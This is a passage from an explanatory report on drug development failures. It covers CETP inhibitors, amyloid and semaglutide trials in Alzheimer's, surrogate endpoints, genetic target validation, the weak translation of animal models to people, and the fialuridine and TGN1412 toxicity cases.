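Torcetrapib's excess deaths are evidence mainly against that molecule, since no later drug in its class increased deaths. Dalcetrapib and evacetrapib are evidence against the idea that raising HDL helps, because they raised it without torcetrapib's blood pressure problem and still had no clinical benefit. Anacetrapib suggests that CETP is a usable but weak target. Its 9 per cent benefit is about what the drop in LDL and similar particles would produce on its own, so the doubling of HDL seems to have added nothing.

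This explanation fits evacetrapib less well, because the drug lowered LDL and should have helped a little. But its trial ended after about two years, while REVEAL ran for four, and most of the benefit in REVEAL appeared late. Common LDL assays also overstate how much CETP inhibitors lower LDL. Merck decided not to seek approval for anacetrapib. Obicetrapib, the newest drug of the class, has a different purpose. Its endpoint in the MEDICI trial, which Campbell describes, is the change in LDL after 84 days.

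### Lowering amyloid in Alzheimer's disease

Alzheimer's researchers had better causal evidence for their main target. Patients' brains contain plaques of amyloid-beta, a protein fragment that two enzymes, BACE and gamma-secretase, cut from a larger protein. Rare mutations that increase amyloid-beta, or its stickier form, cause the disease in middle age. A rare variant found in Iceland reduces amyloid-beta production and appears to protect carriers. Blocking either enzyme therefore seemed a sensible treatment.

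Eli Lilly tested semagacestat, which blocks gamma-secretase, in about 1,500 patients and stopped giving it in 2010. Over 76 weeks, scores for everyday functioning fell by 9.0 points on placebo and 12.6 on the higher dose. Patients on the drug also had more infections and skin cancers.

BACE inhibitors did no better. Merck's verubecestat lowered amyloid-beta in the spinal fluid by more than 60 per cent. But in a trial of 1,454 people with very early Alzheimer's disease, patients on the higher dose worsened over two years by 2.0 points on the CDR-SB, an 18-point scale of memory and everyday functioning, compared with 1.6 points on placebo. Two other BACE inhibitors, atabecestat and umibecestat, lowered cognitive test scores even in people who had no symptoms yet.

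Both enzymes also cut many other proteins, including some that nerve cells and skin need. The harm therefore probably came from blocking the enzymes themselves, which makes it harder to avoid than the harm from torcetrapib. Chemists can design a CETP inhibitor that doesn't raise blood pressure, but a more selective BACE inhibitor would still stop BACE from cutting the other proteins. These failures are evidence against the two enzymes as targets, at least at the doses used, but they don't show whether amyloid drives the disease.

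Antibodies that clear plaques from the brain test that more directly. Lecanemab removed most of the plaque in a trial of 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's. After 18 months, patients on lecanemab had worsened by 1.21 points on the CDR-SB dementia scale, compared with 1.66 for those on placebo, a 27 per cent slower decline. Donanemab slowed decline by 29 per cent in a trial of similar size. Doctors disagree about whether patients would notice a difference of about half a point. Both antibodies can also cause swelling and bleeding in the brain, which has killed a few patients.

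Amyloid thus seems to contribute to the decline, but nearly three quarters of the decline continued after lecanemab had cleared most of the plaque. Plaques begin to form 15 to 20 years before symptoms. By the time patients enter a trial, tangles of another protein, tau, have spread and many nerve cells have died. Treatment may start too late, or other causes may matter more. Trials in people who already have symptoms cannot distinguish between these explanations.

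### Semaglutide and the evoke trials

Researchers came to semaglutide, a diabetes and obesity drug that imitates the gut hormone GLP-1, by a different route. They noticed that people who took such drugs seemed to develop dementia less often. In a study of 176,250 people with type 2 diabetes, those taking GLP-1 drugs had 42 per cent lower odds of dementia. In mice, the drugs reduced several kinds of inflammation and blood vessel damage thought to contribute to Alzheimer's.

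Novo Nordisk tested its drug semaglutide against Alzheimer's disease in two nearly identical phase 3 trials, evoke and evoke+. In November 2025 the company announced that neither had shown a benefit and that it would stop the planned extension (Pharmacy Times, 2025). *Efficacy and safety of oral semaglutide 14 mg (flexible dose)* (Cummings, Atri and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results for 3,808 people with early symptoms and confirmed amyloid. Over two years, patients in evoke worsened by 2.3 points on the CDR-SB dementia scale on both semaglutide and placebo. In evoke+ they worsened by 2.2 points on semaglutide and 2.1 on placebo.

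The trials were large enough to make this negative result firm. They were designed to detect a benefit of 0.44 points, almost exactly what lecanemab achieved. The upper limits of the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the benefit were 0.35 points in evoke and 0.17 in evoke+.

Novo Nordisk announced that semaglutide had improved biomarkers of Alzheimer's, but the evidence is thin. It comes from a spinal fluid substudy of 199 participants, 142 of whom completed it. Cummings and colleagues report 30 measurements, seven of which improved by 7 to 10 per cent with a p-value below 0.05. They did not correct for the number of tests, and chance alone would produce one or two such results. Many of the measurements also move together, so the seven improvements are weaker evidence than seven independent results would be.

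In blood samples from the main semaglutide trials, the tau markers did not change, and GFAP, a sign of stress in the brain's support cells, rose by 5 to 7 per cent. A general marker of inflammation in the blood fell in both trials, so the drug had one of its expected effects on the body, but the disease continued as before. The drug's concentration in spinal fluid was only about 0.5 per cent of that in blood, so too little may have reached the brain.

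Cummings and colleagues suggest several reasons the earlier evidence misled. The patient records covered people with diabetes who did not yet have dementia, often had more inflammation and took the drugs for longer, and they counted all kinds of dementia, not only Alzheimer's. Semaglutide might therefore delay the onset of dementia in such people without slowing Alzheimer's once it has begun. Confounding is also likely, because doctors may prescribe newer drugs more often to healthier or better-insured people.

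Confounding doesn't explain everything, since a pooled analysis of three randomised heart trials had also found 53 per cent less dementia among people on GLP-1 drugs. However, researchers did that analysis after the fact, and the confidence interval for the reduction ran from 14 to 75 per cent.

### When a surrogate endpoint can be trusted

A biomarker works as a surrogate endpoint only if changing it changes the outcome patients care about and the drug has no other large effect on that outcome. A correlation between the biomarker and the outcome in untreated people doesn't establish either condition.

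Lowering LDL cholesterol reduces the risk of heart disease, but raising HDL cholesterol does not. Torcetrapib lowered LDL by a quarter and still failed, because it caused deaths through an effect unrelated to LDL. A surrogate that works well for one drug can therefore be misleading for the next, even if both drugs act on the same target.

Trust in LDL comes from trials of many different drugs. Ray told Campbell that drugs acting through five separate pathways have lowered LDL and prevented cardiovascular events, with about 22 per cent fewer events for each 38 mg/dL reduction in LDL. A side effect of one molecule is unlikely to explain a benefit seen across all five pathways. In July 2026 enlicitide became the first approved pill that blocks PCSK9, a protein that keeps LDL in the blood. Its approval was based only on its effect on LDL, which it had lowered by 56 to 59 per cent at 24 weeks.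 No trial had yet shown that it prevents heart attacks. In November, Novartis's inclisiran, an injection that lowers LDL by reducing PCSK9, cut major cardiovascular events in a phase 3 trial, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Inclisiran reduced major adverse cardiovascular events in topline phase 3 ORION-4 results* (2026). That result makes a similar benefit from enlicitide seem more likely, but it provides little evidence about side effects specific to the pill.

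The record for amyloid is much weaker. The FDA approved the antibody aducanumab in 2021 because it cleared plaques, although only one of its two large trials had shown a clinical benefit. Its maker, Biogen, discontinued it in 2024. Lecanemab and donanemab later showed that clearing plaques can slow decline, but drug developers still can't predict from a brain scan how much a patient will benefit.

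### Inherited variants as natural experiments

The best-established way to check a target before a trial is to study people who inherited a gene variant that makes the target protein less active, much as a drug would. If the protein causes a disease, these people should get the disease less often. Researchers call this method Mendelian randomisation.

It begins with a variant that reliably changes the target or biomarker in question. Parents pass on one of their two copies of each gene at random, so carriers and non-carriers should be alike, on average, in diet, income and smoking. Illness can't change the genes a person was born with, so the disease cannot be the cause of the difference either. Researchers compare how often the two groups get the disease, and then scale the result to the size of the change in the biomarker:

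causal effect per unit = log odds ratio for the disease ÷ change in the biomarker

Suppose a genetic variant lowers a biomarker by 5 units and carriers have 10 per cent lower odds of a heart attack. A drug that lowers the biomarker by 20 units has four times the effect on it, so the predicted odds are 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, times the original odds. This prediction holds only if the variant affects the disease solely through the biomarker and carriers don't differ from other people for some unrelated reason, such as ancestry.

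In *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction* (2012), Voight and colleagues applied the method to HDL by studying a genetic variant that raises HDL without changing other blood fats. If HDL protected the heart as the old correlation implied, carriers should have had 13 per cent fewer heart attacks. They had 1 per cent fewer, which is not a detectable difference. This evidence came too late to inform the development of torcetrapib, but it is consistent with the results of the CETP trials.

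PCSK9 is the great success among drug targets supported by human genetics. Cohen and colleagues reported in *Sequence Variations in PCSK9, Low LDL, and Protection against Coronary Heart Disease* (2006) that some Black Americans have a variant that disables one copy of the gene. They had 28 per cent lower LDL and 88 per cent less coronary disease than people without the variant. Companies developed drugs against the protein, and these prevent heart attacks. However, the review *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* calls PCSK9 an outlier, so the broader record is more informative.

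### How much genetic support helps

In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (2024), Minikel, Painter and colleagues matched drug programmes to genetic findings linking the drug's target to the disease. Programmes with this genetic support were 2.6 times as likely as those without it to get from clinical development to approval. The advantage varied between areas of medicine and between phases, and it grew with confidence that researchers had identified the right gene. The size of the genetic variant's effect hardly mattered, which makes sense because a variant that changes a protein only slightly can still point to a protein that a drug can change much more.

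A 2.6-fold higher success rate is a large difference for a single piece of information. If 9 per cent of programmes without genetic support succeed, about 23 per cent of those with it do. More than three in four programmes with genetic support would still fail, which is expected because a drug with the right target can still be toxic or reach the tissue in too small a dose.

Other analyses also link genetic support for a drug's target to success in trials. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, found that targets with genetic support were more than twice as likely to be approved where the causal gene was clear, and had better results in phases 2 and 3, where efficacy matters most. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* reports that trials that stopped early had 27 per cent lower odds of genetic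 support.

Nearly all of this evidence is retrospective, though. The analysts checked which approved drugs had genetic support, whether or not a company had used it to choose the target. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* therefore says it is unclear how much a company gains by using genetic evidence to select targets. King and colleagues did find that the link held prospectively for genes behind single-gene disorders. These genes provide the strongest kind of evidence but cover few common diseases.

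### What inherited variants cannot show

Many genetic variants affect several traits at once. Carriers of the CETP variants, for example, had higher HDL, lower LDL and less heart disease. The genetics correctly indicated that CETP matters, but it could not show whether HDL or LDL was responsible, and companies mostly pursued HDL. Voight's team could separate the two only because they found a variant in another gene that raised HDL alone.

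For many proteins, nobody has found a genetic variant that is both common enough to study and strong enough to matter. The variant in the HDL study occurs in a few per cent of people, and the team needed about 21,000 heart attack patients and 95,000 other people to get a clear answer. Even then, the confidence interval extended to a 12 per cent reduction in heart attack risk, only just excluding the predicted 13 per cent.

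An inherited variant also acts for a lifetime, while a drug acts for a few years on someone who is already ill. Carriers of certain PCSK9 variants had 28 per cent lower LDL from birth and 88 per cent less coronary disease. In the first large outcome trial of a PCSK9 antibody, LDL fell by 59 per cent but cardiovascular events fell by only 15 per cent over about two years. PCSK9 drugs had a large enough effect to show a benefit despite late, short treatment, but drugs aimed at a weaker target might not. A variant that delays the onset of a disease may also do nothing to slow it once it has begun.

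Pelacarsen, a Novartis drug that failed in November 2026, may have been aimed at the wrong target. It lowers lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), an LDL-like particle that is high in about one person in five. Genes determine about 90 per cent of a person's level, according to DocCheck's *Lipoprotein(a)* (2026). This makes Lp(a) well suited to Mendelian randomisation, and people with genes for high levels have more heart attacks. In the Lp(a)HORIZON trial of more than 8,300 patients with cardiovascular disease, pelacarsen cut Lp(a) by 78 per cent. After a median of 4.7 years, 12.3 per cent of patients on the drug had had a major cardiovascular event, compared with 12.1 per cent on placebo. Steven Nissen, the cardiologist who led the trial, said in NPR's *A promising new medicine against heart disease fails unexpectedly* (2026) that he was shocked.

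European Biotechnology's *Novartis' Lp(a) drug misses Phase 3 endpoint* leaves open whether Lp(a) is the wrong target or needs to fall further. The idea that it needs to fall further looks weaker. Earlier modelling, cited by epocrates, estimated that lowering Lp(a) by about 50 mg/dL for five years would prevent a fifth of cardiovascular events in such patients. Everyone in the trial started at 70 mg/dL or more, so a 78 per cent cut lowered Lp(a) by at least 55 mg/dL. The estimate of the reduction needed ranged from 27 to 138 mg/dL, and if the true figure is near the top of that range, a 55 mg/dL cut would be too small. But the trial recorded about 1,000 events, enough to make it unlikely that the drug truly reduces events by much more than 10 per cent.

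Late treatment is a more plausible explanation. Almudena Castro, a cardiologist in Madrid, argues in SMC España's *Presentan los resultados fallidos del primer ensayo clínico* (2026) that being born with high Lp(a) is very different from lowering it at 60, when the arteries are already damaged. Ray, who still considers Lp(a) a cause of heart disease, told Campbell that lowering it might help only people whose other risk factors are uncontrolled, and the patients in this trial were already on very good treatment. Neither explanation has been tested, and both are easy to propose after a failure. A trial in people with high Lp(a) who have not yet had a heart attack could test both.

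On the same day, researchers reported that a Novo Nordisk drug against IL-6, a protein involved in inflammation, had also failed to prevent heart attacks and strokes. *What we can learn from “slam dunk” trials that failed* (Schwitzer, 2026) quotes the news site STAT, which concluded that genetics was supposed to improve the odds and "did anything but". Two trials are too few to support that conclusion. About 55 per cent of all drugs pass phase 3, so two independent candidates would both fail about one time in five. Even if genetic support raised the pass rate to 70 per cent, both would still fail about one time in eleven.

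## Why results in animal models of disease often do not carry over to people

Before a drug's first trial, most of the evidence that it improves a disease comes from animals. Laboratory animals rarely get human diseases on their own, so researchers cause a similar condition in them. The resulting animal model is usually a mouse or rat with an injury, an altered gene or a transplanted tumour.

### How researchers make a model

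To model a stroke, researchers anaesthetise a rat and block an artery that supplies one side of its brain. They give the drug minutes or hours later and then measure the volume of the infarct, the brain tissue that has died. The injury is a real stroke, but the rat is usually young, male and healthy. Stroke patients are mostly old, and many have had high blood pressure or diabetes for years.

To model an inherited disease in an animal, researchers disable or insert the relevant gene. This works only if the gene does the same job in both species. Children with one faulty copy of a gene called RB1 often develop retinoblastoma, a tumour of the eye, but mice with the same fault do not. McGill and Threadgill (2023), in *Adding robustness to rigor and reproducibility for the three Rs*, explain that a related protein protects the mice, so researchers have to disable the gene for that protein as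 well to produce the tumour. Engineered tumours are also more uniform than those that develop in patients over many years, because the inserted genes switch on in many cells at once.

The simplest cancer model is the xenograft, in which researchers inject human cancer cells under a mouse's skin and measure the tumour with callipers. The mouse must have a weakened immune system, or it would reject the cells, so the model cannot test drugs that work by activating the immune system. The tumour also grows under the skin rather than in the organ where the cancer began. Ireson, Alavijeh and colleagues (2019), in *The role of mouse tumour models in the discovery and development*, describe several improvements, each with its own limitation. Fresh pieces of a patient's tumour keep more of its original biology than cells grown in a dish for years, but they still need a mouse with weak immunity. Researchers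 can instead grow mouse tumours in mice with normal immunity, but then neither the tumour nor the immune system is human.

Most of these models also use a single inbred strain, whose members are nearly identical genetically, so a result may not hold in animals with different genes. McGill and Threadgill give the example of ERBB3, a protein on the surface of gut cells. Early mouse work suggested that removing it protects against bowel cancer, but drugs that block it did little or nothing for patients. Later experiments found that removing ERBB3 reduced the number of polyps in one mouse strain and increased it in another. McGill and Threadgill argue that a test in a second strain would have predicted the trial results. That overstates the case, because opposite results in two strains don't show which strain patients will resemble, though they would have given a company good reason to hesitate.

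### How often animal results carry over

The broadest count is *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024), which drew on 122 systematic reviews comparing animal and human results for 367 treatments across 54 diseases. Of the 281 treatments first studied in animals more than ten years earlier, 50 per cent had reached a human study, 40 per cent a randomised trial and 5 per cent approval. So about one in ten of those tested in people won approval, which is close to the industry's success rate.

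The same article reports "86% concordance" between positive results in animals and in people, which seems to contradict the 5 per cent. This figure compares the shares of animal and human studies that were positive, whereas concordance normally means how often the two agree. Ineichen and colleagues took 62 treatments with at least five animal studies each. Results were positive in 79 per cent of the animal studies, 62 per cent of the human studies and 50 per cent of the randomised trials. They compared the human share with the animal share for each treatment, then pooled the ratios to get 0.86.

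A ratio like this can be high even when animal results predict human results badly. Suppose eight of ten treatments work in animals and seven of the ten work in people, giving a ratio of 0.88. If the three that fail in people all worked in animals, the animal and human results agree for only five of the ten, which is no better than chance. The figures for separate fields suggest that this happens in practice. Circulatory diseases, including stroke, had a ratio of 0.88 and an approval rate of 1 per cent, while cancer had a ratio of 0.66 and an approval rate of 20 per cent (though the cancer ratio is based on only three treatments). An older review, *Animal to human translation*, describes a direct comparison of six treatments, in which animal and human results agreed for three.

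Early human studies, like animal studies, can overstate a treatment's benefit. Many are small and have no control group, and Ineichen and colleagues had to rely on each study's authors to judge whether the result was positive. They think weak design in both animal and early human studies is the more likely explanation for the low approval rate. They cite a comparison of 37 stroke treatments in which the benefit shrank from animals to early trials and again from early trials to phase 3.

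The 5 per cent is also an imperfect measure of animal models. The sample included diets, surgery and behavioural therapy, which often have no company to seek approval. For 49 treatments, the first animal study was published after the first human one, so animal results can't have been the reason for trying them in people. The treatments came from reviews about translation, which researchers may be more likely to write in fields where a treatment has already succeeded.

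In *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues (2026) found 1,257 studies from 1990 to 2010 of new treatments for acute injuries in rodents and rabbits, 20 per cent of which led to human trials. Among 83 drugs with a known outcome, only three (3.6 per cent) became the first of their kind approved for the injury they had treated in animals. Another 29 were approved for other uses. Only 15 had definitively failed in trials, and 27 were still experimental or had no route to approval, so the low success rate partly reflects drugs that nobody has properly tested.

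### The stroke drug NXY-059

NXY-059 traps free radicals, reactive molecules that damage brain cells after a stroke. After many earlier stroke drugs had failed in people, a group of academics and companies drew up the STAIR criteria for animal evidence. The group asked for results from more than one laboratory, in more than one kind of stroke, in both sexes and in primates. Taken together, the studies of NXY-059 met all the criteria. The drug had reduced the area of brain tissue killed by the stroke by 43 per cent on average in rats, mice, rabbits and marmosets.

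The first large trial, SAINT I, seemed to confirm this. Lees, Zivin and colleagues (2006), in *NXY-059 for acute ischemic stroke*, gave 1,722 patients an infusion of the drug or a placebo within six hours of a stroke. After 90 days, patients on the drug had slightly less disability than those on the placebo, with an odds ratio of 1.20 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.01 to 1.42). But they did no better on a standard neurological examination or on a scale of everyday activities.

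The company then ran a trial about twice as large, SAINT II, with 3,306 patients. *NXY-059 for the treatment of acute ischemic stroke* (Shuaib, Lees and colleagues, 2007) reports an odds ratio of 0.94, slightly in favour of placebo. Davis, Diener and colleagues pooled the two trials and found an odds ratio of 1.02, with a confidence interval of 0.92 to 1.13, so the benefit in SAINT I was probably due to chance.

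Macleod and colleagues (2008), in *Evidence for the Efficacy of NXY-059 in Experimental Focal Cerebral Ischaemia*, went back to the animal work. They found nine publications that measured infarcts, with 408 animals in 29 experiments. Only three of the nine reported assigning animals to the drug or the control group at random. Only five reported that the person causing the stroke did not know which group the animal was in. Without such precautions, a researcher may unconsciously pick the livelier rats for the drug, or block the artery a little more thoroughly in the controls. The average benefit depended heavily on how the researchers had worked:

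| Feature of the experiment | Infarct reduction with it | Infarct reduction without it |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 20% | 53% |
| Group concealed from the experimenter | 25% | 54% |
| Rats with high blood pressure | 18% | 48% |

These comparisons rest on few publications, and the same careful laboratories may have contributed to more than one row, so the table doesn't show how much each feature matters. Still, all three rows suggest that the true effect was less than half of what careless experiments on healthy rats had found. Blind assessment of the outcome made no significant difference.

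Bias probably doesn't explain everything, because even the randomised experiments found a 20 per cent reduction. Bath, Gray and colleagues later obtained data on individual animals, including four unpublished studies, for *Effects of NXY-059 in experimental stroke*. They also concluded that the drug protected animals but that bias may have exaggerated the effect. They saw a benefit in animals treated up to 180 minutes after the artery closed, but patients in SAINT II waited 228 minutes on average. Of the patients, 77 per cent had a history of high blood pressure, compared with 7 per cent of the animals.

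NXY-059 may also fail to protect human brain cells. Antonic, Dottori and colleagues (2018), in *NXY-059, a Failed Stroke Neuroprotectant, Offers No Protection*, grew human neurons from stem cells and starved them of oxygen and glucose or exposed them to damaging chemicals. In a randomised and blinded experiment, NXY-059 did not protect the cells at any concentration tested across a thousandfold range, while a mixture of known antioxidants did. This result is suggestive, but a dish of neurons has no blood vessels, so the test would miss a drug that works through them. Showing a difference between species would also require evidence that the drug protects rat neurons in the same test.

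### Inflammation in mice

Researchers had run nearly 150 trials of drugs meant to calm inflammation in critically ill patients, and all had failed. In *Genomic responses in mouse models poorly mimic human inflammatory diseases*, Seok, Warren and colleagues (2013) asked whether reliance on mice explained the failures. They measured gene activity in white blood cells from 167 patients with severe injuries, 244 with burns and four volunteers who had received a small dose of bacterial toxin, and compared the results with those from mice that had undergone similar harm.

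Seok and colleagues selected the genes whose activity had at least doubled or halved in people, and kept the 4,918 that had a measured mouse counterpart. These genes responded very similarly in injured and burned patients, with 97 per cent changing in the same direction and a squared correlation (R²) of 0.91. Between people and mice, R² was at most 0.09, and 47 to 63 per cent of the genes changed in the same direction, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

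Two years later, Takao and Miyakawa reanalysed the same data and reached the opposite conclusion in *Genomic responses in mouse models greatly mimic human inflammatory diseases* (2015). According to Medical Xpress (2014), they objected that Seok's team had counted genes that changed in patients whether or not those genes also changed in the mice. Takao and Miyakawa kept only genes that had changed significantly in both species. Between 77 and 93 per cent of these changed in the same direction in mice and people, with rank correlations of 0.43 to 0.68.

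The choice of genes is enough to produce both results. Suppose 1,000 genes change in patients. In mice, 150 of them also change clearly, and 85 per cent of those go the same way as in people. The other 850 hardly move, so measurement noise decides their direction and half of them match by luck. Across all 1,000 genes, about 55 per cent match, which is what Seok and colleagues found. Across the 150, 85 per cent match, which is what Takao and Miyakawa found. (The two teams also used different statistics, which makes the gap look wider. Squaring the rank correlations gives roughly 0.2 to 0.5.)

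Takao and Miyakawa's result is evidence of shared biology, because two unrelated responses would agree in direction only half the time, even among genes selected for large changes. But it is less useful to someone developing a drug, because picking out the genes that respond in both species requires the human data that the mouse was supposed to predict. If a gene changes in patients but not in mice, mice are a poor test of drugs that target it, and leaving that gene out of the analysis hides the problem. Seok and colleagues had also tried starting from the genes that changed in mice, and R² for the mouse models still did not exceed 0.22.

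The mouse and human responses also differed in ways that don't depend on this choice. Gene activity returned towards normal within four days in mice but took one to six months in patients. Mice are also far less sensitive to bacterial toxin. Per kilogram of body weight, the dose that kills them is more than 100,000 times the dose that has put a person into shock. However, the gene activity measurements all come from blood cells, and Harvard Medical School's *Of Men, Not Mice* notes that the researchers did not extend their conclusion to other uses of mice.

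Weidner and colleagues (2016), in *Defining the optimal animal model for translational research*, blamed the contradiction on subjective filtering of genes. They compared groups of genes that work together, which avoids setting a cut-off for each gene, and found that some mouse models matched human disease much better than others. That seems the most sensible reading, since mouse studies include many different experiments.

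### Results that fail even in the same animal

An animal result can fail to carry over to people because it is true only in the animal, or because it was false in the animal too. The second kind of failure can be explained without any difference between species.

In 2011, scientists at Bayer reported on 67 projects in which they had tried to repeat published findings before starting drug research on them. Their results fully matched the published ones in only about a quarter of the projects. In 2012, Begley and Ellis reported that Amgen had confirmed 6 of 53 "landmark" cancer findings, or 11 per cent. Neither company named the papers, so outsiders couldn't check these figures. McGill and Threadgill describe the Amgen figure as the share of findings that held up in clinical trials, but Amgen was repeating laboratory experiments. The difference matters because failure to reproduce a finding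 in another laboratory is little evidence of whether mice resemble people.

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology did the same kind of work in public. It set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers but managed only 50, from 23 papers, partly because the papers left out necessary details and some of the original researchers did not help. In the results, published in 2021, the typical positive effect was 85 per cent smaller than in the original paper. A coalition of Brazilian laboratories reported in 2025 that it had replicated the results of 15 to 45 per cent of the experiments it repeated, depending on the criterion. Both projects included experiments on cells as well as animals.

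Small experiments can produce much of the exaggeration in animal studies, even when researchers are careful. The median sample in the NXY-059 studies was eight. With eight animals in each of two groups, a difference has to reach about 1.1 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.5 standard deviations, about one experiment in seven will detect it, and each of those will overstate it at least twofold. If journals publish mainly significant results, the published estimates will mostly be exaggerated.

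However, a replication can fail even when the first result was true. Two groups disabled the same gene, MAPK9, in mice and gave them an overdose of paracetamol. One concluded that the gene protects the liver, and the other that it makes the damage worse. McGill and Threadgill report that both were right, and that the results differed because the groups had used two closely related substrains of the same laboratory mouse. A result that doesn't carry over between such similar mice is unlikely to hold for patients in general.

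### Which remedies help with which fault

Random assignment, blinding, larger groups and publication of negative results address false findings, as does having a second laboratory repeat the key experiment before a trial. These measures do not remove the differences between rats and people, so an accurate result from a perfectly run experiment on young, healthy rats may still not hold in patients.

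To find out whether a result that is true in animals will carry over to people, researchers need to test it under conditions the original model leaves out. They can use old animals, animals with high blood pressure and several genetic strains, and give the drug as late as patients would get it. They can also test the drug in human tissue. The clinical trial also has to match the animal experiment, for example in how soon patients get the drug. Spreading experiments across several laboratories helps expose false results and also adds natural variation.

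Practice has improved slowly. Macleod and colleagues note that 36 per cent of animal studies in earlier reviews of other stroke treatments reported random assignment and 29 per cent reported blind assessment. The figures were 65 and 50 per cent in *A meta-analysis of animal studies evaluating the effect of hydrogen sulfide*, which covers 34 stroke studies, most of them from 2015 or later.

*The 5% Problem* argues that making animal studies more rigorous will not make their results carry over to people. Its evidence is that effects tend to shrink when researchers run the studies more carefully or in more realistic conditions, whereas it would expect better studies to translate better if poor quality were the main problem. But a smaller effect can be a better prediction. The careful experiments with NXY-059 found less benefit than the careless ones, which brought them closer to the human result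 of no benefit. Shrinking effects therefore don't show whether rigour helps. That depends on whether drugs that pass strict animal tests succeed in people more often than drugs that pass lax ones.

### Where animal models have worked

Animal models seem to predict patients' responses best when the same mechanism drives the disease in the animal and the patient. Vismodegib blocks a growth signal called Hedgehog, which drives some cases of medulloblastoma, a brain tumour. Ireson and colleagues report that the drug slowed tumour growth by more than 60 per cent in a mouse model of the disease and then made tumours disappear in a phase 1 trial. In mice with human bowel cancer, it slowed growth by 40 per cent, but it did not help bowel cancer patients in phase 2.

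The three drugs that passed Entwistle and colleagues' strict test were palifermin, bone morphogenetic protein 2 and growth hormone. All three are versions of proteins that the human body makes and that do similar jobs in other mammals. Such drugs would plausibly carry over to people more easily than one like NXY-059, though three is a small number.

Some animal models have been useful despite many failures. To model multiple sclerosis, researchers provoke a mouse's immune system into attacking the insulation around its nerves. Ineichen and colleagues credit animal studies with at least partly leading to two approved drugs for the disease, glatiramer acetate and mitoxantrone. A third drug, natalizumab, worked well in both animals and patients. A later candidate, opicinumab, was promising in animal models of the disease but missed its main endpoint in people.

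Several models together can also be more informative than one. The US National Cancer Institute compared xenograft results for 39 drug candidates with their results in phase 2 trials. Candidates that had worked in at least a third of the xenografts were more likely to show some activity in patients. But success against one type of tumour in mice was a poor guide to success against the same type in people, so the xenograft results did not help identify which patients to try a drug in.

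## Toxicity that appears only in people

Developers also use animals to check whether a drug is safe enough to try in people. They usually test it in a rodent and in a larger species, such as the dog or monkey, and raise the dose until the animals fall ill. The human trial then starts far below the highest dose that did the animals no harm. Early trials seriously harm few volunteers, but in 1993, 2006 and 2016, drugs that had passed these tests killed or badly injured people, each in a different way.

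### Fialuridine and delayed liver failure

Fialuridine was a drug for chronic hepatitis B, a viral infection of the liver. In 1993, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health gave it to 15 patients in a trial planned to last 24 weeks. For eight weeks the patients had only mild side effects, and the amount of virus in their blood fell sharply. In June, one of them was hospitalized with a failing liver, 17 days after he stopped taking the drug. The researchers halted the trial at once, but six more patients became severely ill. Five of the seven died and the other two needed liver transplants, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995).

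Fialuridine resembles one of the building blocks of DNA. When the virus copies its DNA, it incorporates the drug, which blocks further copying. Human mitochondria, the structures that supply most of a cell's energy, also contain a little DNA. Jolly, Douglas and colleagues (2020) explain in *The utility of a differentiated preclinical liver model, HepaRG cells* that a transporter protein called hENT1 carries fialuridine into human mitochondria, where it ends up in the DNA. Once the copying enzyme has added several units of the drug in a row, it cannot continue. The mitochondria can run for a while on the DNA and proteins they already have, so the damage stays hidden for weeks. Eventually energy production fails, and fat builds up in the liver and lactic acid in the blood.

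Jolly and colleagues saw a similar delay in cultured human liver cells. They exposed the cells to 10 to 15 times the drug's peak concentration in patients' blood, and energy production fell only after two weeks.

Seven of the ten patients who took the drug for more than two months had the reaction. Earlier trials had lasted four weeks at most. One patient died four months after finishing a 28-day course, but he had gallbladder surgery in between, and the researchers could not tell whether the drug was responsible.

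The usual warning sign was misleading too. Damaged liver cells leak enzymes into the blood, so doctors normally treat a rise in these enzymes as a sign of harm. In hepatitis B, the enzymes also rise when the immune system kills infected cells, which often happens when a treatment works. Researchers took the rises they saw in the earlier trials as good news, and in the fatal trial the enzymes hardly rose.

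*Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice* (Xu, Nishimura and colleagues, 2014) lists doses of fialuridine that caused no significant abnormalities in animals. The highest dose in the clinical trial was 0.25 mg per kilogram of body weight a day.

| Animal | Daily dose per kg | Multiple of highest human dose | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3 mg | 12 | 90 days |
| Monkey | 25 mg | 100 | 30 days |
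| Mouse | 50 mg | 200 | 90 days |
| Rat | 500 mg | 2,000 | 30 days |

The standard explanation is that animals' mitochondria do not take up the drug as human ones do. Xu and colleagues support this with evidence from mice, whose mitochondria seem to lack the transporter that carries the drug in. For monkeys, the length of the study may matter as much, since they took the drug for only 30 days and every patient who fell severely ill had taken it for at least nine weeks. In a study done after the trial, rats given a huge dose for ten weeks had normal liver enzymes but raised lactate, which could be a mild form of the human reaction. Woodchucks, which carry a virus related to hepatitis B, later developed fatal liver damage when researchers dosed them for about three months. The toxicity can therefore occur in at least one other species, but the usual test animals did not show it under standard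 test conditions.

Xu and colleagues then tried mice in which human cells made up more than 90 per cent of the liver. At 400 mg/kg of fialuridine a day, these mice were lethargic by the third day, while ordinary mice stayed healthy for two weeks. Only the human parts of the liver were damaged. Blood tests showed harm within 14 days even at 2.5 mg/kg, ten times the highest human dose. Sofosbuvir, a related drug that is safe for the liver, did not cause this damage. A specialised cell culture, in which liver cells grow in a fixed pattern alongside other cells, also shows the difference between species. *Key Challenges and Opportunities Associated with the Use of In Vitro Models* reports that fialuridine harmed human liver cells at about 5 micromolar but left rat cells largely unharmed at 100 micromolar. These demonstrations are convincing, but the researchers already knew which drug was toxic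 and roughly why. Nobody knew that in 1993, and the Institute of Medicine knew of no test then available that would have predicted the deaths.

### TGN1412 and the immune system

TGN1412 was an antibody meant to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis. On 13 March 2006, six healthy men in London received it in its first human trial, and two others received a placebo. Within about 90 minutes, the six had headaches, pain and fever. Their immune cells were releasing huge amounts of cytokines, the signalling proteins that drive inflammation, and within a day several of their organs were failing. All six survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

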